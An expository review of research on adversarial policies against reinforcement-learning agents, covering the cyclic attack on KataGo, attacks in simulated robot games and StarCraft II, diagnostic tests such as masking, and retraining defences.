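The second adversary found a different weakness. In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a *liberty*. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a loop of stones. It then slowly surrounds the loop from outside, fills its remaining liberties and captures it.

KataGo seems unable to evaluate how safe such a loop is. It typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests that as information travels around the loop, the network counts the same liberties more than once. These positions are rare in ordinary play. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against hardened Go programs, and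 most of the reliable attacks they found were again cyclic.

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games on a public server. The comparison is slightly unfair because its search modelled the human players as KataGo. Even so, its poor results against humans rule out ordinary good play as the reason it beat KataGo, whereas in many of the PPO results the adversary may have won that way.

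### Win rates by the victim's search budget

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary at 600 visits per move. They included victims without the passing restriction to check that the restriction wasn't causing the losses.

| Victim's visits per move | Passing restriction | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
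| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

They estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman above 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The last two win rates are imprecise, since 36 wins in 50 games is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%. An appendix gives 76.7% for the victim with 10 million visits. That victim also ran 1,024 searches in parallel, compared with ten for the victim with a million visits, which speeds up play but makes each visit less useful.

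More search helps the victim. A Go expert on the team selected ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. The positions came from games against an earlier adversary, which had trained only against victims using up to 256 visits.

The fully trained adversary learned to set deeper traps. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier adversary's games, so KataGo has to look further ahead to see the danger. In five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

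More search didn't help the adversary in the same way. Against a victim using 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more may have made it slightly worse. Its advantage seems to come from what it learned about the victim rather than looking further ahead.

### Access and compute compared with the PPO attacks

Wang and colleagues describe the attacker's access as *grey-box*, meaning the attacker can run the victim's network on any position and read its output, but cannot read its weights. Gleave and colleagues' original attack had only black-box access.

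| | PPO attack on the robot games | Cyclic attack on KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Needed during training | Games against the victim and their results | The victim's move probabilities for any position |
| Needed during play | The adversary's own observations | A simulator and a model of the victim's moves |
| Experience, compared with the victim's training | Less than 3% of the time steps | Less than 2% of the games |
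| Computation | About 8 hours on four processor cores | About 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training |

The two attacks needed similarly small shares of the victim's training experience, but their computation differed greatly, partly because of the victim's search. A victim with 131,072 visits requires that many network evaluations for each of its moves. An attacker can stop training earlier, though. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary won 94% of games after 1,206 GPU-days, and the remaining thousand GPU-days added less than two percentage points.

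In each experiment, Timbers and colleagues used about 128 of Google's specialised TPU chips to play games and another four to train the network. They trained for one eighth as many learning steps as AlphaZero, but this doesn't convert directly into a share of the victim's computation.

These figures don't show that planning is necessary against a strong board-game program. Wang and colleagues do not report trying PPO against KataGo, which was a far stronger victim than the robots. An attack using less compute might have found the passing trick, since random moves near the edge won nearly half the games in some conditions.

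An attacker may also need less access to exploit a weakness than to find it. Without further training, and with its search still modelling KataGo, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. After studying the adversary's games, the team's Go expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, without a computer's help and without being able to query the program's network.

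## What the attacks exploit and how far their win rates can be compared

A novice can beat the cyclic Go adversary, so its wins against KataGo must come from a weakness in KataGo rather than from good play. The evidence for other attacks is seldom that clear. An adversary can win by misleading the victim through what the victim observes, by playing the game better, or by exploiting a flaw in the rules, and these can't be distinguished by win rate alone. A developer would have to correct the victim's reactions in the first case, train a stronger player in the second, and change the rules in the third.

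| How the adversary wins | If the victim can't see it | Against other trained agents | If the developer repairs the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misleads the victim | Wins mostly stop | Wins continue only if they share the weakness | Wins continue |
| It plays better | Wins continue | Wins continue | Wins continue |
| It uses a flaw in the rules | Wins continue | Wins continue | Wins stop |

Real attacks can combine these, so the tests below usually show which one dominates.

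### Hiding the adversary from the victim

Guo and colleagues repeated the masking test from the original attack in five games. They zeroed every number in the victim's observation that describes the adversary and left the adversary's policy unchanged. The table gives the victim's non-loss rate before and after masking.

| Game | Against the reward-gap adversary | Against the baseline adversary |
|---|---|---|
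| Kick and Defend | 14% → 94% | 45% → 97% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26% → 98% | 48% → 97% |
| Sumo Humans | 53% → 67% | 65% → 68% |
| Sumo Ants | 86% → 87% | 91% → 95% |
| StarCraft II | 2% → 24% | 64% → 98% |

Masking removes almost all of the adversary's wins in Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, so both attacks depend on what the victim sees. In Kick and Defend, the masked kicker scored in at least 94% of games, although untrained goalkeepers' wins had suggested that kickers often miss an open goal. Seeing an unusual goalkeeper may cause some of those misses, unless Guo and colleagues happened to choose a more accurate kicker.

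In Sumo Ants, masking makes no difference because the reward-gap adversary forces draws by jumping out of the ring. Masking alone couldn't have revealed this flaw in the rules, since it would also make no difference against an adversary that simply wrestled well.

In StarCraft II, the reward-gap adversary still won 76% of games against the masked victim. Guo and colleagues suggest that it wins through a stronger policy rather than by misleading the victim. Results against the baseline adversary support this, since masking raised the victim's wins from 18% to 65% and cut its losses from 36% to 2%. The masked victim can therefore still play reasonably well, and beating it in 76% of games takes some skill.

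### What masking cannot show

Masking also changes how the victim plays. In Sumo Humans, it lowered the victim's wins against the baseline adversary from 34% to 12%, probably because a wrestler that can't see its opponent struggles to attack it. The adversary's wins also fell slightly, from 35% to 32%, while draws rose from 31% to 56%. These figures come from Guo and colleagues, who nevertheless describe the result as an increase in the adversary's win rate.

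To separate the effect of the attack from the general cost of blindness, researchers also need to test the masked victim against an ordinary opponent. Let $w(o,v)$ be the win rate of opponent $o$ against version $v$ of the victim. The useful quantity is how much more masking costs the adversary than it costs an ordinary opponent:

$$\Delta=\big[w(\text{adversary},\text{normal})-w(\text{adversary},\text{masked})\big]-\big[w(\text{ordinary},\text{normal})-w(\text{ordinary},\text{masked})\big].$$

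For Gleave and colleagues' runner, $\Delta=(86-1)-(47-78)=116$ percentage points. Guo and colleagues don't report how their masked victims did against ordinary opponents, so $\Delta$ is unknown for StarCraft II. If masking raised an ordinary opponent's win rate there from 52% to 90%, $\Delta$ would be $(98-76)-(52-90)=60$ points, and the adversary would depend on the victim's view much more than we would infer from the drop from 98% to 76% alone.

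A large $\Delta$ doesn't prove that the victim reacted unreasonably. A footballer's feint, for example, works only on a defender who can see it, but feinting is part of playing well. In You Shall Not Pass, the recordings show that the victim did react unreasonably, because the runner falls without being touched.

The choice of replacement values also matters. Gleave and colleagues used an opponent's typical starting position, while Guo and colleagues used zeros, which may describe a posture that no opponent ever takes. A better test might show the victim a recording of an ordinary opponent while the victim physically faces the adversary.

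### Looking inside the victim's network

If an adversary misleads the victim, the victim's network may enter states that it rarely enters in ordinary games. To test this, Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations (the outputs of the network's hidden units) at each of 20,000 time steps per opponent. They then fitted a *Gaussian mixture model* to the activations from games against an ordinary opponent:

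$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}w_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

Here $x$ is the vector of 128 activations. Each $\mathcal N$ is a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and the weights $w_k$ sum to 1. A low $\log p(x)$ means the network is in a state that rarely occurs against the ordinary opponent.

The adversaries produced the least likely victim activations of all the opponents tested. An opponent moving at random produced activations that were only slightly more likely, yet it almost never won outside Kick and Defend, so unusual activations alone are not enough to make the victim lose. In Sumo Humans, even other ordinary opponents produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's.

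Guo and colleagues fitted one model to games against an ordinary opponent and another to games against the baseline adversary, then used both to examine the reward-gap adversary. They conclude that the two attacks exploit similar weaknesses in the robot games, apart from Sumo Ants, but different ones in StarCraft II. The robot result fits the adversaries' similar postures. The StarCraft result has a simpler explanation. A strong opponent and one that mostly survives without winning lead to different games, so the victim's activations would differ even if neither adversary exploited a weakness in the victim's network.

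Bui and colleagues used t-SNE to map the victim's activations, with similar activations placed close together. Their imitation-based adversaries pushed the victim's activations into different regions of the map than earlier attacks did, and they argue that this helped training reach a better result. But the same separation appears in all four games, including You Shall Not Pass and Sumo Ants, where the imitation-based adversaries did no better than the reward-gap attack.

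### Testing adversaries on other agents

An adversary that beats only its own victim has probably found a weakness specific to that agent. Guo and colleagues tested the best of the six adversaries from each method in 100 games against a trained agent it had never played. This table gives each adversary's non-loss rate, first against its own victim and then against the other agent.

| Game | Reward-gap adversary | Baseline adversary |
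|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 91% → 70% | 83% → 60% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 89% → 60% | 84% → 64% |
| Sumo Humans | 94% → 82% | 93% → 74% |
| Sumo Ants | 89% → 88% | 61% → 45% |
| StarCraft II | 98% → 92% | 64% → 58% |

For the reward-gap adversary, the largest drops are in Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, where masking showed that it depends on the victim's view. The smallest drop is in Sumo Ants, where it can jump out of the ring against any opponent. One would expect this pattern if the two tests measure the same thing.

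In StarCraft II, the reward-gap adversary avoided defeat in 92% of games against the new agent, compared with 58% for the baseline. Both rates were six percentage points lower than against the original victim, so the reward-gap adversary's lead comes from its better results against that victim, not from better transfer. Its high rate against the new agent may mean that it is simply a strong player, or that the new agent and the original victim share a weakness, since Guo and colleagues trained both with PPO on the same platform.

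The comparison is less clear in You Shall Not Pass. With 100 games, each rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the difference between 60% and 64% could be due to chance. The second runner's origin is also unclear, since Gleave and colleagues list only one trained pair for this game.

Guo and colleagues also trained adversaries against mediocre victims, which had less self-play training and won only 18% of games against the well-trained victims. The next table shows these adversaries' win rates, or non-loss rates in Sumo Ants. Its last column gives the same measures for the adversaries from the masking test, which trained directly against the well-trained victims.

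| Game | Trained and tested against mediocre victims | Trained against mediocre, tested against well-trained | Trained and tested against well-trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 88% | 70% | 86% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 93% | 77% | 74% |
| Sumo Humans | 55% | 50% | 47% |
| Sumo Ants | 86% | 84% | 85% |
| StarCraft II | 98% | 90% | 98% |

In three of the five games, practising against a weaker victim does not seem to have made the attacker less successful. An attacker who can't play the deployed agent thousands of times could therefore train a substitute with less compute and practise against that. This may work less well the more the substitute's training differs from the real victim's. The cyclic Go adversary, for example, rarely beat programs from other developers.

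### Why the baseline scores 86% in one paper and about 50% in others

Researchers have run the baseline attack against the same runner in You Shall Not Pass many times and got very different results. Much of the difference comes from whether they report the best adversary or the average. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), who introduced IMAP in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, point out that an attacker can train several adversaries and use the strongest.

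| Source | What the baseline figure summarises | Ordinary blocker's win rate | Baseline attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Best of five runs | 47% | 86% |
| Wu and colleagues | Average of eight runs | – | Just above 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | Average of six runs | 40% | About 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | Best of six runs | 40% | 84% |
| Bui and colleagues | 1,000 test games | 38% | 56% |
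| Zheng and colleagues | One success rate | – | 59.64% |

Guo and colleagues' results show that selecting the best adversary can account for nearly the whole gap. Their baseline averaged about 50%, but its best adversary won 84%, almost matching the win rate in the original paper. If both figures describe the same six adversaries, the other five averaged about $(6\times50-84)/5\approx43\%$, barely more than an ordinary blocker. The baseline attack therefore seems to fail in most runs and do very well in a few. If win rates varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, the best of five adversaries would win about 85% on average.

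Selection doesn't explain all the differences in win rates. The ordinary blocker won 38% of games in Bui and colleagues' test, compared with 47% in the original paper. Nobody retrained either robot for this comparison, and each test had 1,000 games, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Something else about the set-up must have changed, such as the simulator or how the policies choose their actions. Changes like these may also shift an adversary's win rate.

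The rewards may also have differed. Guo and colleagues started from the original attack's code, but if they trained their baseline on the game's full reward, which favours a standing block, it was less likely to learn the original adversary's tactic of lying down. They probably kept the intermediate rewards, since they write that robots can't learn basic skills such as standing without them.

The choice of victim also affects win rates in the other robot games. Gleave and colleagues' win rates in Sumo Humans varied so much between wrestlers that testing only one could give very different results depending on which was chosen. Guo and colleagues chose victims that had resisted the baseline.

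The no-contact rule also lowers the later win rates in sumo by turning some of the adversary's wins into draws. In Bui and colleagues' rerun, the baseline drew 39% of its games in Sumo Humans, and some of those draws might have been wins under the original paper's rules.

These differences can hide a real improvement when researchers compare figures from separate papers. Wu and colleagues' attack won 60% of games, while the baseline won only about 50% under the same conditions. Zheng and colleagues call this improvement marginal because they compare the 60% with the 59% that the baseline won in their own rerun.

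### The main methods side by side

The reported gains in this table are relative to a control from the same paper, except for the Go attack, which has no control. They show what each method added in its own experiments and do not rank the methods.

| Method | What the attacker must observe | What training optimises | Games | Runs behind the figures | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Results of games | Wins | Four robot games | Best of five | 86% against 47% for an ordinary blocker |
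| Wu and colleagues | Victim's observations and actions | Wins and changes in the victim's actions | You Shall Not Pass, Pong | Average of eight | 60% against 50% in You Shall Not Pass |
| Guo and colleagues | Both players' rewards | Reward gap | Four robot games, StarCraft II | Average of six | 24 points in You Shall Not Pass |
| Gong and colleagues | Both players' rewards | Reward gap and novelty for the victim | Five robot games, StarCraft II | Average of five | 76% against 66% in You Shall Not Pass |
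| Bui and colleagues | Victim's state and actions, both players' rewards | Reward gap, with predicted actions as input | Four robot games | Variation between runs not given | 72% against 36% in Sumo Humans |
| Zheng and colleagues | Game state and victim's success | Victim's failures and new situations | Two robot games | One success rate per game | 84% against 60% in You Shall Not Pass |
| ARCS | Victim's observations and actions, both players' rewards | Reward written by GPT-4o, then deviations in critical states | Three robot games, three driving tasks | Not given | 85% against 51% in You Shall Not Pass |
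| Casper and colleagues | Victim's internal values | Ordinary reward | Simulated football | 20 victims | Same score in a tenth of the steps |
| Li and colleagues | Full game state during training | Team's failure and target actions for victims | StarCraft battles, robot teams | Five | Best attack in 10 of 12 tasks |
| Ma and colleagues | Only the victims in view | Adversary's reward, with a policy for each number of visible victims | Two chasing games | Three victims, three adversaries for each | Prey caught in 58% of games, against 78% |
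| Wang and colleagues | Victim's move probabilities | Wins, using search | Go | One adversary, 1,052 games | 95.7% wins at 4,096 visits |

### Reruns by other groups

Several groups have rerun the older attacks to compare them with their own, most recently in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 paper that introduced ARCS. In You Shall Not Pass, the reruns gave fairly similar results. A typical baseline adversary wins 50% to 60% of games against the runner, and a typical reward-gap adversary wins 66% to 74%.

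This agreement is reassuring, but these were not independent evaluations, because each group was promoting a new attack and had less reason to tune the older ones carefully. The groups also used different rules and training budgets, and their results in this game all depend on one runner. Ma and colleagues used a better design for testing whether an attack works in general. In every scenario, they trained three victims from different random seeds, then three adversaries against each victim, so a single unusually vulnerable victim or lucky adversary could not decide the result.

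## Retraining the victim and attacking it again

A developer whose agent has lost to an adversary can train the agent against that adversary until it stops losing, then freeze it again. An attacker can then repeat the attack on the retrained victim. This second attack matters because a defense that stops one adversary may not stop another. In Wang and colleagues' work on Go, blocking KataGo's early passes stopped their first adversary but not the next one they trained.

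Retraining reverses the roles in the original attack. The adversary is now frozen and part of the environment, and the victim learns a best response to it. A best response to one opponent may do badly against others, so a retrained victim needs three tests. Let $v_1$ be the retrained victim, $a_0$ the adversary it trained against, and $a_1$ a new adversary trained against $v_1$. As before, $w(o,v)$ is the win rate of opponent $o$ against victim $v$.

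| Measurement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| $w(a_0,v_1)$ | Resistance to the old adversary |
| $w(a_1,v_1)$ | Resistance to a new attack |
| $w(\text{ordinary},v_1)$ | Whether the victim can still play normally |

Retraining the victim directly reduces the original adversary's success rate, so a low value is expected. The success rate of a new adversary trained against the retrained victim is closer to what a developer needs to know, because a real attacker can also train against the new version.

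### A runner that learns not to fall

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in You Shall Not Pass from its existing weights in two ways. One version played only against the adversary. The other played against either the adversary or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random before each game. Both versions cut the old adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%.

The runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The runner with mixed training mostly kept that ability, although the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. Masking the runner's view weakened it more, letting the ordinary blocker win 78% of games. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on information about its opponent that helps in normal games but is easy for an adversary to manipulate.

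They then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner. Both new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, so judged by win rate alone, the defence did not help. But the old adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones won by lying flat on the ground and tripping it.

Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign of progress, because the attacker could no longer rely on confusing the runner. That is plausible, and masking the retrained runner's view would show how much the new attack still depends on what the runner sees. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so the weakness to tripping existed before retraining, and the first attack had won without using it.

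It is also unclear how low the new adversaries' win rate could have gone. The blocker and the runner have different tasks, and nobody knows how often a perfect blocker would beat a perfect runner. If no runner can reliably get past a body on the ground, part of the new adversaries' success is due to the game rather than to weaknesses in this runner's policy.

### Keeping the ability to play normally

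Wu and colleagues retrained their two victims only on games against the adversary. Both then beat it in more than 95% of games. Against an ordinary opponent, however, the runner won an average of 16.3% of games (range 6% to 25%), and the Pong victim won 41.4% (range 40% to 44%).

Wu and colleagues give no figures for the same match-ups before retraining. The original runner won about 53% of games against an ordinary blocker in Gleave and colleagues' tests, so 16.3% is probably a severe drop. The Pong result is less alarming, since two equally good players would each win at most half the games. Neither figure measures resistance to a new attack, because Wu and colleagues did not report repeating their attack after retraining.

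They suspected the choice of training games was the cause. Suppose retraining could produce one of two policies. Policy X beats the adversary in 95% of games and an ordinary opponent in 16%, while policy Y beats them in 90% and 50%. If every training game is against the adversary, training favours X. If half the games are against each opponent, X wins 55.5% overall and Y wins 70%. Y has the higher overall win rate as long as less than about 87% of the games are against the adversary.

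Guo and colleagues tried such a mixture in five games, using their reward-gap adversaries. They tested each victim in 100 matches against an ordinary opponent. The table gives the victim's win rate.

| Game | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 12% | 12% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 60% | 59% |
| Sumo Humans | 75% | 81% |
| Sumo Ants | 34% | 41% |
| StarCraft II | 46% | 83% |

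Mixed training preserved ordinary play in all five games. The small changes in the robot games could be due to chance. In Kick and Defend, the kicker scored in only 12% of its games before retraining, so its scoring rate could not have fallen much.

The StarCraft victim became a much better player after retraining for 2.2 million iterations, about twice as long as the adversary had trained. The extra practice evidently helped against ordinary opponents too. This improvement suggests the original victim was far from fully trained, which would also help explain why the adversary beat it in 98% of games.

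### Retraining on a weak adversary

A developer doesn't know which attack the next opponent will use. Guo and colleagues therefore retrained one set of victims against the reward-gap adversaries and another against the baseline adversaries, then tested each set against both kinds of adversary. The table gives the victim's non-loss rate.

| Game | Original victim against reward-gap adversary | Retrained on reward-gap, against reward-gap | Retrained on reward-gap, against baseline | Retrained on baseline, against reward-gap | Retrained on baseline, against baseline |
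|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 26% | 68% | 66% | 35% | 73% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 30% | 93% | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| Sumo Humans | 63% | 90% | 82% | 71% | 80% |
| Sumo Ants | 97% | 98% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| StarCraft II | 2% | 89% | 99% | 4% | 87% |

In StarCraft II, the victim retrained on the baseline adversary avoided defeat in 87% of games against that adversary. Against the stronger adversary it avoided defeat in only 4%, compared with 2% for the original victim. The baseline adversary had mostly learned to survive, so the victim learned almost nothing from it about stopping an opponent that attacks well.

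In You Shall Not Pass, either kind of retraining protected the runner from both adversaries, probably because both attacks produce similar postures. Retraining against one adversary seems to protect against another only when both use the same tactic.

Guo and colleagues recommend retraining against the strongest adversary available. Their results support this in StarCraft II and Kick and Defend, where victims retrained on the reward-gap adversary did much better against it and still coped fairly well with the baseline adversary. But every adversary in the table had trained against the original victim. The cross-tests therefore measure how well a defence works against a second existing adversary, which is a harder test than facing the adversary used in retraining but easier than facing a new attack on the retrained victim.

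### Letting the attacker learn faster than the victim

Repeating the cycle of attack and retraining may not make the victim any harder to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, an attacker beats a victim that always plays rock by always playing paper. The retrained victim switches to scissors, the next attacker plays rock, and the victim then switches to paper. Each retrained victim beats the previous attacker but loses every game to the next one.

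Liu and colleagues use this game to show that several common training schemes never settle on a safe strategy, including those in which both players switch to a best response and those in which both make small adjustments at the same speed. Their defence instead lets the attacker learn much faster than the victim, so the victim always practises against an attack close to the worst it could face.

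Suppose a victim plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the best attack is paper, against which the victim loses 0.3 points a game on average. The victim then moves 0.1 of its probability from rock to scissors, giving 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Paper is still the best attack, but the victim now loses only 0.1 points a game. If it had switched entirely to scissors, it would have lost 1 point a game against rock.

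Another step of the same size would have the victim play rock and paper with probability 0.3 each and scissors with probability 0.4. It would then lose an average of 0.1 points per game to an opponent that always plays rock. The victim has to take smaller steps to get closer to the safe strategy of playing each move equally often.

In a general game, the attacker controls the other agent for a share $b$ of its actions (the attack budget), and the agent's original policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ chooses the rest. Let $V^\nu$ be the victim's expected reward. The defence looks for the victim policy with the best worst case:

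$$\max_{\pi_\nu}\ \min_{\tilde\pi_\alpha}\ V^\nu\big(\pi_\nu,\ (1-b)\hat\pi_\alpha+b\,\tilde\pi_\alpha\big).$$

The first version of the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. The attacker finds its best policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ against the current victim.
2. The victim takes one small gradient step to increase its reward against that policy.

An exact best response at every round is too expensive in most games. In the second version, both players therefore take single gradient steps,

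$$\tilde\pi_\alpha\leftarrow\mathcal P\big(\tilde\pi_\alpha-\eta_\alpha\nabla_{\tilde\pi_\alpha}V^\nu\big),\qquad \pi_\nu\leftarrow\mathcal P\big(\pi_\nu+\eta_\nu\nabla_{\pi_\nu}V^\nu\big),\qquad \eta_\nu\ll\eta_\alpha,$$

where $\mathcal P$ turns the result back into valid probabilities. Because the attacker's step size $\eta_\alpha$ is much larger than the victim's step size $\eta_\nu$, the attacker should stay close to a best response while the victim slowly changes. When training ends, the algorithm picks one of the victim's versions from the whole run at random.

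The original policy acts for a share $1-b$ of the time, so a victim trained with a small budget also gets plenty of practice against ordinary play. This method mixes single actions, whereas Guo and colleagues mixed whole games. With $b=1$, the original policy never acts, and the objective does not reward the victim for playing well against it.

### What the proof covers

Liu and colleagues prove that both versions approach the best possible worst case. Let $W(\pi_\nu)$ be the victim's expected reward against the strongest attack within the budget, and let $W^*$ be the highest value of $W$ that any victim policy can reach. After enough rounds $T$,

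$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}W(\pi_\nu^t)\ \ge\ W^*-\delta,$$

for any chosen tolerance $\delta>0$. This is a stronger result than one might expect. Gradient methods can normally get stuck at a policy that no small change improves but a large one would. The proof rules this out with a property called *gradient domination*: if a player's policy is far from its best response, some direction still has a sizeable gradient.

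The guarantee depends on several assumptions.

- Both policies are tables with a separate probability for every action in every state. Neural networks and continuous movements fall outside the theorem.
- The players know the exact gradients. Liu and colleagues say that the proof extends to gradients estimated from recorded games.
- The *mismatch coefficient* is finite. It compares how often play visits each state with how often games start there. A state that accounts for 10% of play and 0.1% of starts has a ratio of 100.
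- The result concerns the average over all versions of the victim. The last version could be much worse than the average.

The mismatch condition is hard to meet. If a wrestling match always starts with both robots upright, a position where one is falling has a starting probability of zero, so the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no useful limit on training time. Starting some matches from unusual positions would help.

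For the version with exact best responses, the theorem gives a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many rounds. This appears too optimistic, because one step of the printed proof limits the victim's shortfall by the *square* of a gradient's size, but gradient domination supports only the size itself. On a gentle slope, for example, a shortfall of 0.01 can come with a gradient of 0.01, whose square is only 0.0001. Without the square, the same argument gives $1/\delta^4$, so halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many rounds.

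For the practical version, the proof sets the victim's step size in proportion to $\delta^8$ and the attacker's to $\delta^4$. With a tolerance of $\delta = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, the attacker's steps are 10,000 times larger than the victim's. The number of rounds grows as $1/\delta^{10}$, so halving the tolerance takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. The theorem explains why the attacker should learn faster, but a developer couldn't use its settings to train a robot.

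### Renewed attacks on the hardened wrestlers

Liu and colleagues first tested the defence in Kuhn poker, which is small enough for a program to calculate the exact best attack. Training against this attack gave the least exploitable victims and the most consistent results. The version with two learning speeds came close when the attacker learned fast enough, and both did better than training at equal speeds. The approach worked here even though the victims were neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

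In RoboSumo, the simulated wrestling game for legged robots, the researchers compared their two-speed defence with training at equal speeds, self-play and *fictitious play*, in which each player trains against a mixture of its opponent's past policies. They trained victims with each method for 30 million steps, then froze them and trained new attackers against them with PPO for 20 million steps. The new attackers scored lowest against the victims from the two-speed defence.

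The developer may not know how much control an attacker will have, so Liu and colleagues also varied the budget used in the defence independently of the new attack's budget. The table gives the attacker's score, where 0.50 is an even match.

| Defence | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Trained with budget 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
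| Trained with budget 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Trained with budget 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Each attack was least successful against the victim trained with the same budget. Training for too strong an attacker does little harm, since the weakest attack scores 0.44 against a victim trained for full control, compared with 0.38 against the victim trained for that attack. Training for too weak an attacker has a larger effect, raising the score of the full-control attack from 0.50 to 0.71. A large training budget is therefore the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know how strong the attacker will be.

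The 0.50 in the bottom right corner is the lowest score an exact best response could get. Both wrestlers have the same body and goal, so an attacker with full control could always get an even result by playing exactly like the victim. A perfect victim would hold the attacker to 0.50, but a PPO attacker would also score 0.50 if it learned to wrestle as well as the victim and missed a weakness. The attack's score of 0.90 against the undefended victim shows that PPO can find weaknesses in this game, but not that 20 million steps are enough to find any that remain after 30 million steps of defence.

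### Go programs trained on the cyclic attack

KataGo's developers used a defence that took less compute than playing against an adversary. In December 2022, they set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack on loops of stones. Online players then found other arrangements that caused the same mistake. The developers added those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent.

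This *positional adversarial training* leaves almost all training games unchanged, so it should do little harm to ordinary play. But KataGo plays both sides from the chosen positions. It learns what to do after a trap has begun to form, and only for traps similar to those already found.

Tseng and colleagues' new adversaries beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024, even though both had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network that earlier researchers had tested.

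One of these adversaries won 91% of games against the 2023 network when the network searched 512 positions per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is enough for superhuman play. The new attack doesn't use a loop. Tseng and colleagues call it the *gift* attack because KataGo repeatedly gives the adversary two stones. It weakens faster than the cyclic attacks as KataGo searches more. A human expert could reproduce the attacks, so exploiting the hardened network's weaknesses doesn't require an adversary program.

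The gift attack is clearer evidence that the defence failed than the tripping attack in You Shall Not Pass. Tripping might be good play against any runner, but a strong Go player has no reason to keep giving stones away in a losing exchange.

### When a renewed attack fails

A new adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on what the best possible adversary could achieve, so a low rate may mean either that the retrained victim is robust or that the search failed to find its weakness.

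The baseline attack's results vary so much between runs that a search can miss a weakness by chance. If one run in six found a strong attack, for example, five runs would all miss it about 40% of the time, since $(5/6)^5\approx0.40$, and a developer would need 17 runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

If an attack on the retrained victim fails, another attacker with the same access, algorithm and amount of training would probably fail too. The developer should also run the identical attack on the original victim, because if it fails there as well, its failure against the retrained victim is not evidence that the defence works. Other attacks are worth trying too, since a victim may resist PPO and still lose to an adversary that explores more widely or can read the victim's network.

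A program can check every possible attack and rule out a weakness only in small games such as Kuhn poker. In large games, the search for weaknesses has to continue after deployment, but it does not have to involve training an adversary. For example, several of the positions in KataGo's training came from people who had found new versions of the cyclic attack while playing online.
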